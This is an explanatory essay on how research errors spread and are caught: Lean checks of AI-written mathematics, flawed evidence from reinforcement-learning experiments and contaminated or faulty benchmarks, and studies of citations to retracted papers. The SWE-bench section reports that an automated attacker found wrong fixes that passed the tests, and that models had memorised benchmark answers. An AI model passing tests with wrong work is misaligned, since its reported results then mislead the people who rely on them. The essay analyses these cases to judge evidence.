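A proof assistant can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false:

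`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

If someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and forgets to exclude zero, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but nobody could prove it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because it can produce a true theorem about the wrong thing.

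An expert can see the problem with the Fermat example in seconds. But when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, just stating a theorem can take thousands of lines of code. The company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Xena reports that the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases on the list. The writer considers Axiom's proof of the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

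A machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups would be good evidence against one kind of mistake in its definitions. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the theorem's list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if the definition of "simple group" were too narrow, the theorem would be easier to prove, and a successful proof would be little evidence that the definition was right.

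A formal proof may also take a published theorem as an assumption, which is often sensible when proving it would fill a book. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalisations, lists the "megatheorems" that its papers cite and warns that people still need to check how the collection states them. If one is false or stated too strongly, the kernel will still accept whatever follows from it.

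Running the check can be difficult. Anthropic has formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. When the company asked Xena's writer to look at the code, the writer's computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A Lean check also cannot show whether a theorem matters or who deserves credit for it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand AI agents had proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Checking the proof in Lean took a further 17 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, who with Levent Alpöge had obtained similar results for related equations, says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denies that their work influenced the result. Gusev and Bernal Neira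 (2026) report both accounts in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* and say they cannot settle who did what.

While people were still reviewing the 166-page report, the first two papers to study the construction took it as given and examined what it depends on. This would have been quite risky before proof assistants, but Lean had already checked the logic, so the main remaining risk was that the formal statement did not match the announced result.

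### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal AI model. They cover 372 groups of problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. In February of that year, OpenAI had attempted the ten problems of a challenge called First Proof. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts found a mistake in a proof OpenAI had been confident about, and that the company then thought at least five of its other proofs were probably right.

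The manuscripts had been checked to different degrees. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Xena estimates that about 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 without any. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who saw the code next to the paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

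OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. The correction was unusually quick, and it was thorough because OpenAI withdrew the dependent papers along with the faulty one. It was also easy, because all three papers were in the same collection and others had had little time to build on them.

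OSVerify is an AI system that looks for mistakes in proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, without using a proof assistant. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), its developers report running it on eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems and finding a nontrivial mistake in every one. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

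The theorems held up in all eleven papers, which strongly supports the idea that theorems tend to survive errors in their proofs and suggests that this can be true of AI-written mathematics too. But the sample is small, and these papers were on central problems, which were likely to attract experts willing to help with repairs. Errors may be as common in the hundreds of other manuscripts without Lean code, and few of those will get the same attention.

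AI review can also miss errors that break a proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a manuscript that OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted and its coding agent Codex reviewed. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. The way OSVerify searches for mistakes may matter more than who made the model. Although OpenAI's models both wrote and reviewed the paper, which could have made their errors correlated, OSVerify also ran on a general-purpose model, and in another case that model was OpenAI's own.

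*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the release as an example of results arriving faster than mathematicians can understand and check them. In its account, an unchecked manuscript in a repository becomes a debt only when someone uses it to support a later claim or decision. On that view, OpenAI could safely publish hundreds of unchecked proofs if everyone treated them as unchecked. That would be difficult, because some are presented as solutions to famous problems, and other mathematicians would like to build on them.

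### Yang–Mills and the expert committee

In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. As 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954. Physicists use it to describe the strong nuclear force, among other things, but nobody had shown that the quantum version was mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

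OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. In early November, the committee was checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones. Its members later wrote that, for a problem like this, a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they concluded that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory.

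Simpler quantum theories, such as ones whose particles never interact, have been well defined for decades, so a theorem has to specify which theory it is about. The committee devised stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. Yang–Mills theory therefore exists in the required sense, but the Lean check alone had not shown this. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction depends on.

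The committee had held back the proof while it did this, and many people objected. A delay prevents others from relying on a result before anyone knows what it establishes, but it also stops them from helping to check it. Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay, but they decided that the wider physics community should set the policy. On 25 November they released the rest of their OpenAI material, marked it as unassessed, and listed the problems they knew about.

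### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

In early December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which there are no exotic spheres in four dimensions. An exotic sphere is continuously equivalent to the ordinary sphere but not smoothly equivalent to it. Two shapes are continuously equivalent if there is a continuous map from one to the other with a continuous inverse. They are smoothly equivalent if there is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. A smooth map can have a continuous inverse that isn't smooth. For example, y = x³ maps the number line smoothly to itself, but the graph of its inverse is vertical at zero, so the inverse is not smooth there. The two lines are still smoothly equivalent, because another map between them, y = x, is smooth in both directions.

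OpenAI proved in two ways that exotic spheres exist. One proof detects them with Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, and the other uses monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics. Lean has checked only the monopole proof. Morrison (2026) regrets this in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, because the Khovanov proof follows a programme that Morrison helped to develop.

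The formal theorem provides one exotic sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that a public check accepted the proof with only Lean's standard axioms and no gaps. The theorem's statement is easier to check than the Yang–Mills one because Mathlib already defines smooth spaces and the maps between them. The theorem does not cover some of the papers' other claims, including that there are infinitely many exotic four-dimensional spheres.

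If someone finds a fatal error in the Khovanov proof, the monopole proof will still refute the conjecture, but any claim that rests only on the Khovanov proof will lose its support. Morrison, who jokes that without a Lean proof it might all be nonsense, has published a plan for formalising the argument and invited people to work on it with their AI systems.

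## Shared models and benchmarks in machine learning

Results in machine learning often lack independent confirmation. Many teams train the same few models and score them on the same few sets of test questions, called benchmarks. A hidden flaw in a popular model or benchmark can mislead every team that uses it, and because these teams publish quickly, the flaw can affect many papers within months.

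### Training a model to reason

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models to solve problems whose answers a program can check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) credits the model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular.

The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program compares each one with an answer key. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. GRPO, the usual training algorithm, compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO then adjusts the model to make the wording of above-average answers more likely and that of below-average answers less likely. The process repeats with new problems, often for hundreds of steps.

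In 2025 much of the academic work on this method used Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone could download them, and the method improved them more than other models. Some of the results were surprising. One team reported that training on a single problem was enough to improve a model. Another reported gains after replacing the answer key with whichever answer the model gave most often.

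### Rewards at random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how bad the rewards could get before training stopped working. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, which got 49.4 percent of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark right before this training.

| Which answers earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct ones | 29.1 |
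| Ones that matched the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Ones that matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Ones picked at random, with a 50 percent chance each | 21.4 |
| Any that put an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters as much improvement as correct ones. Among the other models tested, OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards, while random or incorrect rewards helped Meta's Llama models little or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also retested the single-problem method and a method based on the model's most common answer, and found that both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the others.

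Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 percent of its answers. It had no way to run the code, but these answers were right more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90 percent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" before this training raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent.

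Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, a rule in GRPO. Once a word's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, say 20 percent, clipping blocks rewards from pushing it further in the same direction. A word with a probability of 0.5 can reach either limit, 0.4 or 0.6, so random pushes roughly cancel out. For a word at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping only blocks downward pushes. Words that were already very likely therefore tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance.

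### Understated starting scores

A reported gain also depends on the score measured before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated this starting score. Other researchers had measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64 percent on MATH-500, 15 points above the figure *Spurious Rewards* used. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly.

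If we keep the final scores from *Spurious Rewards* but use 64.3 percent as the starting score, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5. The gain from rewarding the model for boxing its answer becomes a loss of 1.1 points.

This calculation may be too harsh. In the comments on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, a version of the audit on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that a better test might also raise the scores after training by 15 points. The auditors agreed that someone should retest both models in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not available. They narrowed their main point, saying that if better settings alone can raise a model's score, a higher score after training doesn't show that the model reasons better. The reader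 concluded that the papers had given too little evidence for their claims, which is fairer than concluding that the claims were false.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, later made this kind of comparison for released models. Scoring programs often look for the answer in a box, while an untrained model may just write "the correct answer is B". Lyu scored the same outputs with programs from public code and with one that recognised both forms. Across four pairs of trained and untrained models, the average gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 points with the program that recognised both forms, so 82 percent of the apparent gain came from where the models wrote their answers.

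The same problem hardly affected MATH-500, where both the trained and untrained models usually used the box. It also almost disappeared in a pair of larger models trained differently. So Lyu's result is a good reason to distrust claims that mathematical training improved these small models at other subjects, but it does not account for their gains in mathematics.

### Problems the model had already seen

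In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a more serious flaw. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and correctly answered 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. Qwen reproduced none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark.

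MATH-500 had almost certainly been in Qwen's training data, a problem called contamination. *Spurious Rewards* had already reported some evidence of this. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's training data ended, no substitute for correct rewards raised the score by more than 4.5 points. Each set has only 30 questions, so this is weak evidence by itself.

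Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Qwen improved steadily when trained with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They concluded that random rewards help Qwen recall answers it has memorised.

The contamination is well established, but it may not fully explain the gains. Long arithmetic expressions differ from contest problems in other ways, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Wu and colleagues also had to give partial credit for close answers, because the model almost never got every decimal right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination is the cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training two versions of OLMo-2, from different stages of its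 development, on the same answers and random rewards. The results differed, so what a model has learned beforehand matters, but that could be memorised answers or useful habits.

Some later research already assumes that contamination is the main cause of the effect. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the model. It treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so its interpretation would be doubtful if contamination were not the main cause.

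### Which conclusions survived

The claim that models in general can learn to reason almost as well without correct answers to learn from did not hold up. The evidence for it came mostly from Qwen models and from benchmarks they had partly memorised. If ten papers all find a gain on Qwen and MATH-500, one flaw can produce the same error in each, so they are not ten independent confirmations. Errors were also correlated in the ego depletion studies, but those studies agreed largely because journals left out studies that failed to find the effect.

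Wu and colleagues reproduced the random-reward result, and nobody disputes that Qwen's measured score goes up, but the interpretation has changed. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues suggested that the training brought out useful reasoning the model had learned earlier. In their February 2026 revision, they warned that such gains need not "reflect genuine capability improvements". The *Spurious Rewards* page for the ICML 2026 conference also recommends random rewards as a routine control, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

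Training with correct rewards still worked, both for OLMo and for Qwen on the newly generated arithmetic. Most of the disputed experiments were also small. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*, argued in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that leading companies were using far more computing power, enough to teach models new behaviour. The faults in the academic papers are therefore little reason to doubt the companies' progress.

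A related claim, that training tolerates many wrong rewards, holds only for some models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40 percent of questions reversed, against 76 percent with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed. Qwen had also partly memorised MATH-500, so its result may overstate how much noise it can tolerate.

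The problem was exposed much faster than in the earlier cases. The single-problem paper appeared in April 2025, Shao and colleagues released their work on 27 May, and Wu and colleagues published the contamination tests in July. The contamination had gone unproved since the Qwen2.5 models came out in 2024, though other researchers had warned that year that earlier Qwen models might have trained on benchmark questions. Unlike the laboratories that failed to find amyloid-beta star 56, anyone with the right computers could download the same model and repeat the experiment in days.

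### Data leakage across the sciences

Contamination is one form of data leakage, in which information from the test gets into training. Suppose a hospital trains a program to detect cancer in scans and tests it on other scans of the same patients. The program may do well by recognising the patients, and then fail on new patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found published reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 30 fields and 648 papers when last updated in May 2024.

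The list counts only errors that someone has looked for and reported. Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a vast underestimate in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, because systematic checks in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled. An affected paper may still be partly right, since a program can be useful even if leakage inflated its measured accuracy.

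Unlike the Qwen papers, most of these 648 papers probably do not share one faulty model or dataset. Many teams seem to have made the same kind of mistake separately, so correcting one paper does not correct the others. An error in a single paper can still spread widely. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations when someone discovered the leakage about three years later.

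### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix real software bugs. Each of its 500 problems comes from a public project, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes automated tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one, after three software engineers checked each problem. Companies then quoted scores on it when launching models. OpenAI also used it to help judge how dangerous its models might be, according to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

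Eighteen months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped using the scores. It had re-examined 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent. Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. For one problem, a correct fix failed unless it included a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared only in the tests.

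The 138 problems were unusually hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. But OpenAI considered 82 of them (59.4 percent), or 16 percent of the benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible to pass. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84 percent, and the best score was already 80.9 percent.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had been trained on some of the benchmark's answers, and each could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points of the benchmark score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

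The tests can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5 percent of the problems sampled. Scores can therefore be too high or too low, and adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct them. This mainly undermines comparisons between recent models a few points apart. The early improvement was much larger, and OpenAI still thinks the benchmark measured it well.

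### A year of citations

On 6 May 2025, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a journal from the publisher of *Nature*, published a meta-analysis of 51 studies on ChatGPT in education. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on students' learning. According to Government Technology, they suggested that governments could introduce policies to promote its use.

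The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. TechSpot's *Major ChatGPT education study retracted after flaws found* reports that the publisher no longer had confidence in the results because of discrepancies in the analysis, and that the authors had not replied to its messages.

By then the paper had 504 citations, 262 of them in the same publisher's journals, according to flyingpenguin's *Integrity Breach*. That is about ten a week for 50 weeks, whereas the 2006 paper on amyloid-beta star 56 averaged fewer than three a week over sixteen years. Few papers will collect citations this fast, because ChatGPT was an unusually popular subject, but a paper can collect hundreds even when a journal acts within a year.

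The 504 citations are an upper limit on how many papers relied on the result directly, because some citing papers may only mention it in an introduction. The blog's author had found no citing paper with a warning attached. The retraction does not show that ChatGPT fails to help students. In the clinical meta-analyses, researchers could remove a bad trial and recalculate. Here the fault was in the meta-analysis itself, and the notice did not identify the discrepancies, so anyone who had relied on the average would have to recalculate it from the 51 studies.

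## Whether later papers rely on the flawed results they cite

The ChatGPT paper had 504 citations by the time the journal retracted it. Researchers still cite many papers after they are retracted. *Retracted, but still cited* (Thornhill, 2026) matched the retractions in the Retraction Watch database with an open citation index and counted 979,533 citations of retracted papers. Of the citations with a usable date, 323,756 (about a third) came after the retraction.

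Most retracted papers get only a few citations after retraction (the median is three). The best-known exception is Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a measles vaccine to autism, which has been cited 1,519 times since *The Lancet* retracted it in February 2010.

Some citations appear after a retraction only because the citing authors had finished their manuscripts before the notice came out. If we leave out the first year after each retraction, 207,410 late citations remain. Thornhill found that the share ranges from 19 to 45 percent, depending on the rule for what counts as "after". Few earlier studies state all the choices behind their counts, so their figures are hard to compare.

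Cabanac and Weber-Boer's *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences* counted the citing articles instead. In 2005, 0.18 percent of biomedical articles cited a paper that was already retracted. The paper gives 1.69 percent for 2024, although its counts (13,927 articles out of 983,837) come to 1.4 percent. Part of the increase is probably because there are many more retracted papers to cite. Mohasel Arjomandi's *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) counted 13,210 papers first retracted in 2023, more than in any earlier year.

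Hugo Studd and colleagues doubt that editorial notices deter anyone from citing a paper. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes their study of 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher in Iran. Editors had retracted 23 of the papers, attached an expression of concern to 38 and some other notice to 41, and left 70 unmarked. Citations of marked and unmarked papers followed a similar pattern, peaking about four to five years after publication.

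Mohasel Arjomandi, by contrast, found that citations fell clearly after retraction. In each of the five years before retraction, 11,788 biomedical papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as comparison papers from the same journal and year. In the year after retraction they received 0.66 times as many, and the year after that 0.47 times as many.

Both findings could be right. Most of the notices on Asemi's papers were milder than a retraction, and according to Studd and colleagues, many appeared only on the journals' web pages and never reached the databases that researchers search. The notices also came an average of five years after publication, when citations were about to fall anyway. We can't learn much about retraction in general from 23 retracted papers by one researcher, so the larger sample is the better guide.

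### What a late citation shows

None of these counts measures whether the citing papers relied on the flawed results. Mohasel Arjomandi cites an earlier study in which only 5.4 percent of passages citing a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction. This suggests that most citing authors either did not know about the retraction or did not think it worth mentioning. But if they cited the paper only as background, its flaws do not affect their own results.

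The counts also leave out much of the reliance that matters. About two-thirds of the dated citations in Thornhill's data came before the retraction or on the same day, and a paper that relied on a false result a week before the error was exposed is undermined as much as one that relied on it a week after. The counts also omit papers that depend on the result only through another paper, such as the subsidy estimate (C) in the wheat example. To find out how much later work depends on a retracted result, someone has to follow the citations outwards and read the papers.

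### Downstream of one *Nature* paper

Paul van der Vet and Harm Nijveen traced citations of the 2012 paper on the protein SIRT2 and cell death, which *Nature* retracted in February 2014. In March 2014 they used Scopus, a large citation database, to find every paper that cited it, every paper that cited those papers, and so on until they found no more. When they repeated the search a year later, the number of papers had grown from 187 to 1,626.

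Only 57 of these cited the *Nature* paper directly, and van der Vet and Nijveen read them all. Twenty-eight were reviews, and all but one stated the main finding as fact. Another of the 57 was the critique that had prompted the retraction. Only two of the other 56 indicated that anything was wrong. One called the finding controversial, and the other mentioned the retraction.

That figure overstates the problem. Thirty-seven of the 57 papers were already in the database in March 2014, about two weeks after the retraction, so they could not have been expected to mention it. The fairer figure is that two of the 20 papers added later mentioned it, which is still poor.

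Twenty-six of the papers that directly cited the *Nature* paper reported original research. They cited it 14 times in their introductions, 17 times in their discussions, three times in their results and once in their methods. Citations in an introduction usually supply background. Those in a discussion are harder to classify, because researchers argue for their interpretation there and may have used the SIRT2 finding as support. Van der Vet and Nijveen did not judge whether any conclusion depended on the finding, and listed this as a question for future work.

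More than 1,500 papers in the network cited the *Nature* paper only indirectly. That was too many to read, so van der Vet and Nijveen searched Scopus for papers that mentioned both sirtuins (the family of proteins that includes SIRT2) and necrosis (the form of cell death in question). Ten of the indirect citers matched, and none of them repeated the retracted finding in a way that anyone could trace to the *Nature* paper. One did say that blocking SIRT2 reduces cell injury, but it cited a paper outside the network for this.

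Van der Vet and Nijveen think this is because researchers who use a well-known finding cite the original paper directly. That seems likely for a paper in *Nature* that the journal also promoted with a commentary. They suggest that a result from an obscure journal would spread more slowly, but that its link to the source might be lost as it spread.

The search was a weak test, though. It matched only ten of the 57 papers known to cite the finding directly, presumably because the other 47 did not have the search terms in their titles or abstracts. It could also have missed most of the indirect papers that mentioned the finding. A paper that made SIRT2 central to its argument would have been easier to catch, so the search is better evidence against heavy reliance than against passing mentions. Even so, it could have missed papers that relied on a conclusion drawn from the finding without naming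 the finding itself.

Also, only 27 months had passed since publication, and nobody had yet cited 64 percent of the papers in the network. An error that takes three or four steps to reach a treatment or a textbook would not have had time to do so. Two later papers supported the SIRT2 finding, so it may be true, and the case may show how a retracted claim spreads without being an example of error.

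### Harm as a shortfall in citations

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a much larger sample. They matched 39,449 retracted papers with a database of about 210 million publications and followed citation chains for up to six steps. They reported that retracted papers harm indirect citers more than direct ones, and that the harm grows with distance along the chain.

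By "harm" they mean a shortage of citations. For each citing paper, they took the average number of citations received by papers in the same journal and field from about the same year, and calculated

harm = 1 − (the paper's citations ÷ the average for comparable papers).

Harm is the percentage by which a paper's citations fall below the average, so a paper with 6 citations where the average is 10 has a harm of 40 percent. Among papers that cited a flawed paper directly, the median harm was between 11 and 19 percent in each of the first four years analysed and reached 40 percent by the tenth. Among papers six citation steps away, it was already between 42 and 47 percent in the first four years.

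But most papers get fewer citations than the average, whether or not they have any connection to a retracted paper. Suppose a journal publishes ten papers, none of them connected to a retraction, and nine get 5 citations each while one gets 55. The average is 10, so nine of the ten papers have a harm of 50 percent, and so does the median paper. Citation counts in real journals are lopsided in the same way, so we should expect a positive median harm in almost any group of papers.

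Huang and colleagues did not report the same figure for papers at the same distances from similar papers that had not been retracted, so they could not show that retracted work was responsible.

The rise with distance may also have a mundane explanation. Mohasel Arjomandi found that papers citing retracted work have longer reference lists (a median of 51 references, against 34 for other papers) and are more often reviews, which tend to attract many citations. Direct citers are therefore probably cited more than the typical paper. Six steps out, the chains must include a large part of the scientific literature, so the sample increasingly resembles ordinary papers, with their ordinary shortfall. The median would then rise even if no error had spread.

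A real shortfall in citations would mean that other researchers paid less attention to a paper. That would not be evidence of spreading error either, because researchers can neglect a sound paper or cite a false one heavily. After a large replication had failed, the 1998 ego depletion paper was still getting almost 200 citations a year.

Mohasel Arjomandi repeats Huang and colleagues' finding in a survey of earlier work, without mentioning the missing comparison. The citation is harmless because nothing in Mohasel Arjomandi's own analysis depends on the finding.

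### Retracted papers cluster together

If errors spread along citations, papers that cite retracted work should turn out to be wrong more often than other papers. Mohasel Arjomandi's main test, which bears on this, covered 10.5 million biomedical papers that were published between 2015 and 2023 and had not been retracted by the end of January 2024. Mohasel Arjomandi recorded which of them cited an already retracted paper, then counted how many were themselves retracted by October 2026.

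| References to retracted papers | Papers | Retracted later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,277,289 | 0.035% |
| One | 187,735 | 0.27% |
| Two | 23,200 | 0.51% |
| Three or four | 6,175 | 0.83% |
| Five or more | 1,451 | 0.76% |

The rate levels off at the end because 70 percent of the papers in the last row are reviews, which journals almost never retract. Excluding reviews, the rate keeps rising, to 2.3 percent. Some of the pattern comes from journals that retract many papers at once, but among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work were still about three times as likely to be retracted.

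Spreading errors do not seem to be the main reason. Papers that a retracted paper had *cited* were also more likely to be retracted later, by a factor of about 3.8 within the same journal and year. An error in a new paper can't get into an older paper that it cites, so something else must connect the two. Groups of bad papers that cite one another would produce an association in both directions. The raw association was strongest for papers that cited a paper-mill product, as we would expect if many of them came from the same mills.

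Citing retracted work is a weak signal for finding bad papers. Of the papers retracted later, 84 percent had cited no retracted work, and journals later retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references. Some of the other 991 may still rely on false results that nobody has traced, and journals often take longer than the test's 33 months to retract a paper.

### Damage to neighbouring research

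Retractions can also affect papers that did not cite the retracted work. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) examined more than 1,100 retractions and followed older papers on closely related subjects. After the retraction, these papers received 5 to 10 percent fewer citations than comparison papers, and the decline lasted. The decline was steeper when the paper was retracted for fraud or misconduct than for an honest mistake. Researchers also published fewer new papers in the affected fields, and those fields received less funding.

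Unlike Huang and colleagues, Azoulay and colleagues compared the affected papers with unaffected ones, so their study is much better evidence that retractions change what other researchers do. Whether the change is harmful depends on the reason for it. Azoulay and colleagues think their evidence fits researchers avoiding a tainted field to protect their own reputations. In that case, sound work suffers because of errors in related papers, and the damage comes as much from exposing the error as from the error itself. But they could not rule out that researchers left because they had learned that the field's foundations were weak, which would be a sensible correction.

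### Which findings are easiest to retract

Readers have to hear about a retraction before they can act on it. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested a prediction from a simple model that O'Connor had built with other colleagues. People in the model start out unaware of a false finding. They can hear it from a contact, and once they believe it, they can learn from another contact that a journal has retracted it. The model assumes that people don't pass on news of a retraction to anyone who never heard the finding, because the news would mean nothing to them.

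In the model, people pass on news only for a while, so some who believe a finding never hear that it was retracted. News of a retraction spreads further when more people know the finding, and soon stops spreading when few do. Because a finding has had more time to become known before a late retraction, a late retraction can leave fewer people with the false belief than an early one.

Memon and colleagues checked this against 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. They matched each with papers of the same year, journal, discipline and citation count before the retraction, then compared their citations over the next five years. The more citations a paper had before its retraction, the more citations it lost afterwards relative to its matches. The percentage loss also tended to be larger for highly cited papers, although some of these differences were not statistically significant and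 papers with no citations did not fit the pattern. Highly cited papers also got more attention online around the time of their retraction.

The SIRT2 case does not fit this well, since most of the later papers that cited that famous finding did not mention its retraction. But that is one paper over a single year, and researchers who dropped the citation because they knew of the retraction would not appear in the citation network. Memon and colleagues also could not separate approving citations from critical ones.

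A late retraction may reach a larger share of those who believed the finding, but they have had longer to build on it, and the model doesn't include that later work. The model therefore doesn't show that journals should wait, and Memon and colleagues themselves warn against basing policy on it. More usefully, they suggest that journals should work hardest to publicise retractions of little-known papers, since nobody else will publicise them.

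### The case that bad results do little damage

There is little evidence that errors spread far, and some people think there is a good reason for this. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues on the blog Experimental History that in the long run the best research is basically all that matters. Marginal Revolution's *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* (2023) quotes his definitions of two kinds of problem. Food safety is a weak-link problem, because overall quality depends on the worst food. Venture capital is a strong-link problem, because an investor can afford many failed start-ups if one becomes enormously valuable.

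Mastroianni thinks science works like venture capital. Scientists have abandoned phlogiston, the luminiferous ether and geocentrism, and their current beliefs are not a random mixture of the best and worst ideas in history.

Most citations only mention a result, so most papers would hold up without any one of their references. Researchers who do need a result have to get it to work themselves, and they tend to drop it if they can't, as several laboratories did with amyloid-beta star 56. Even among meta-analyses that had included retracted trials in their calculations, the VITALITY study found that about four in five kept the same direction and statistical significance when those trials were removed.

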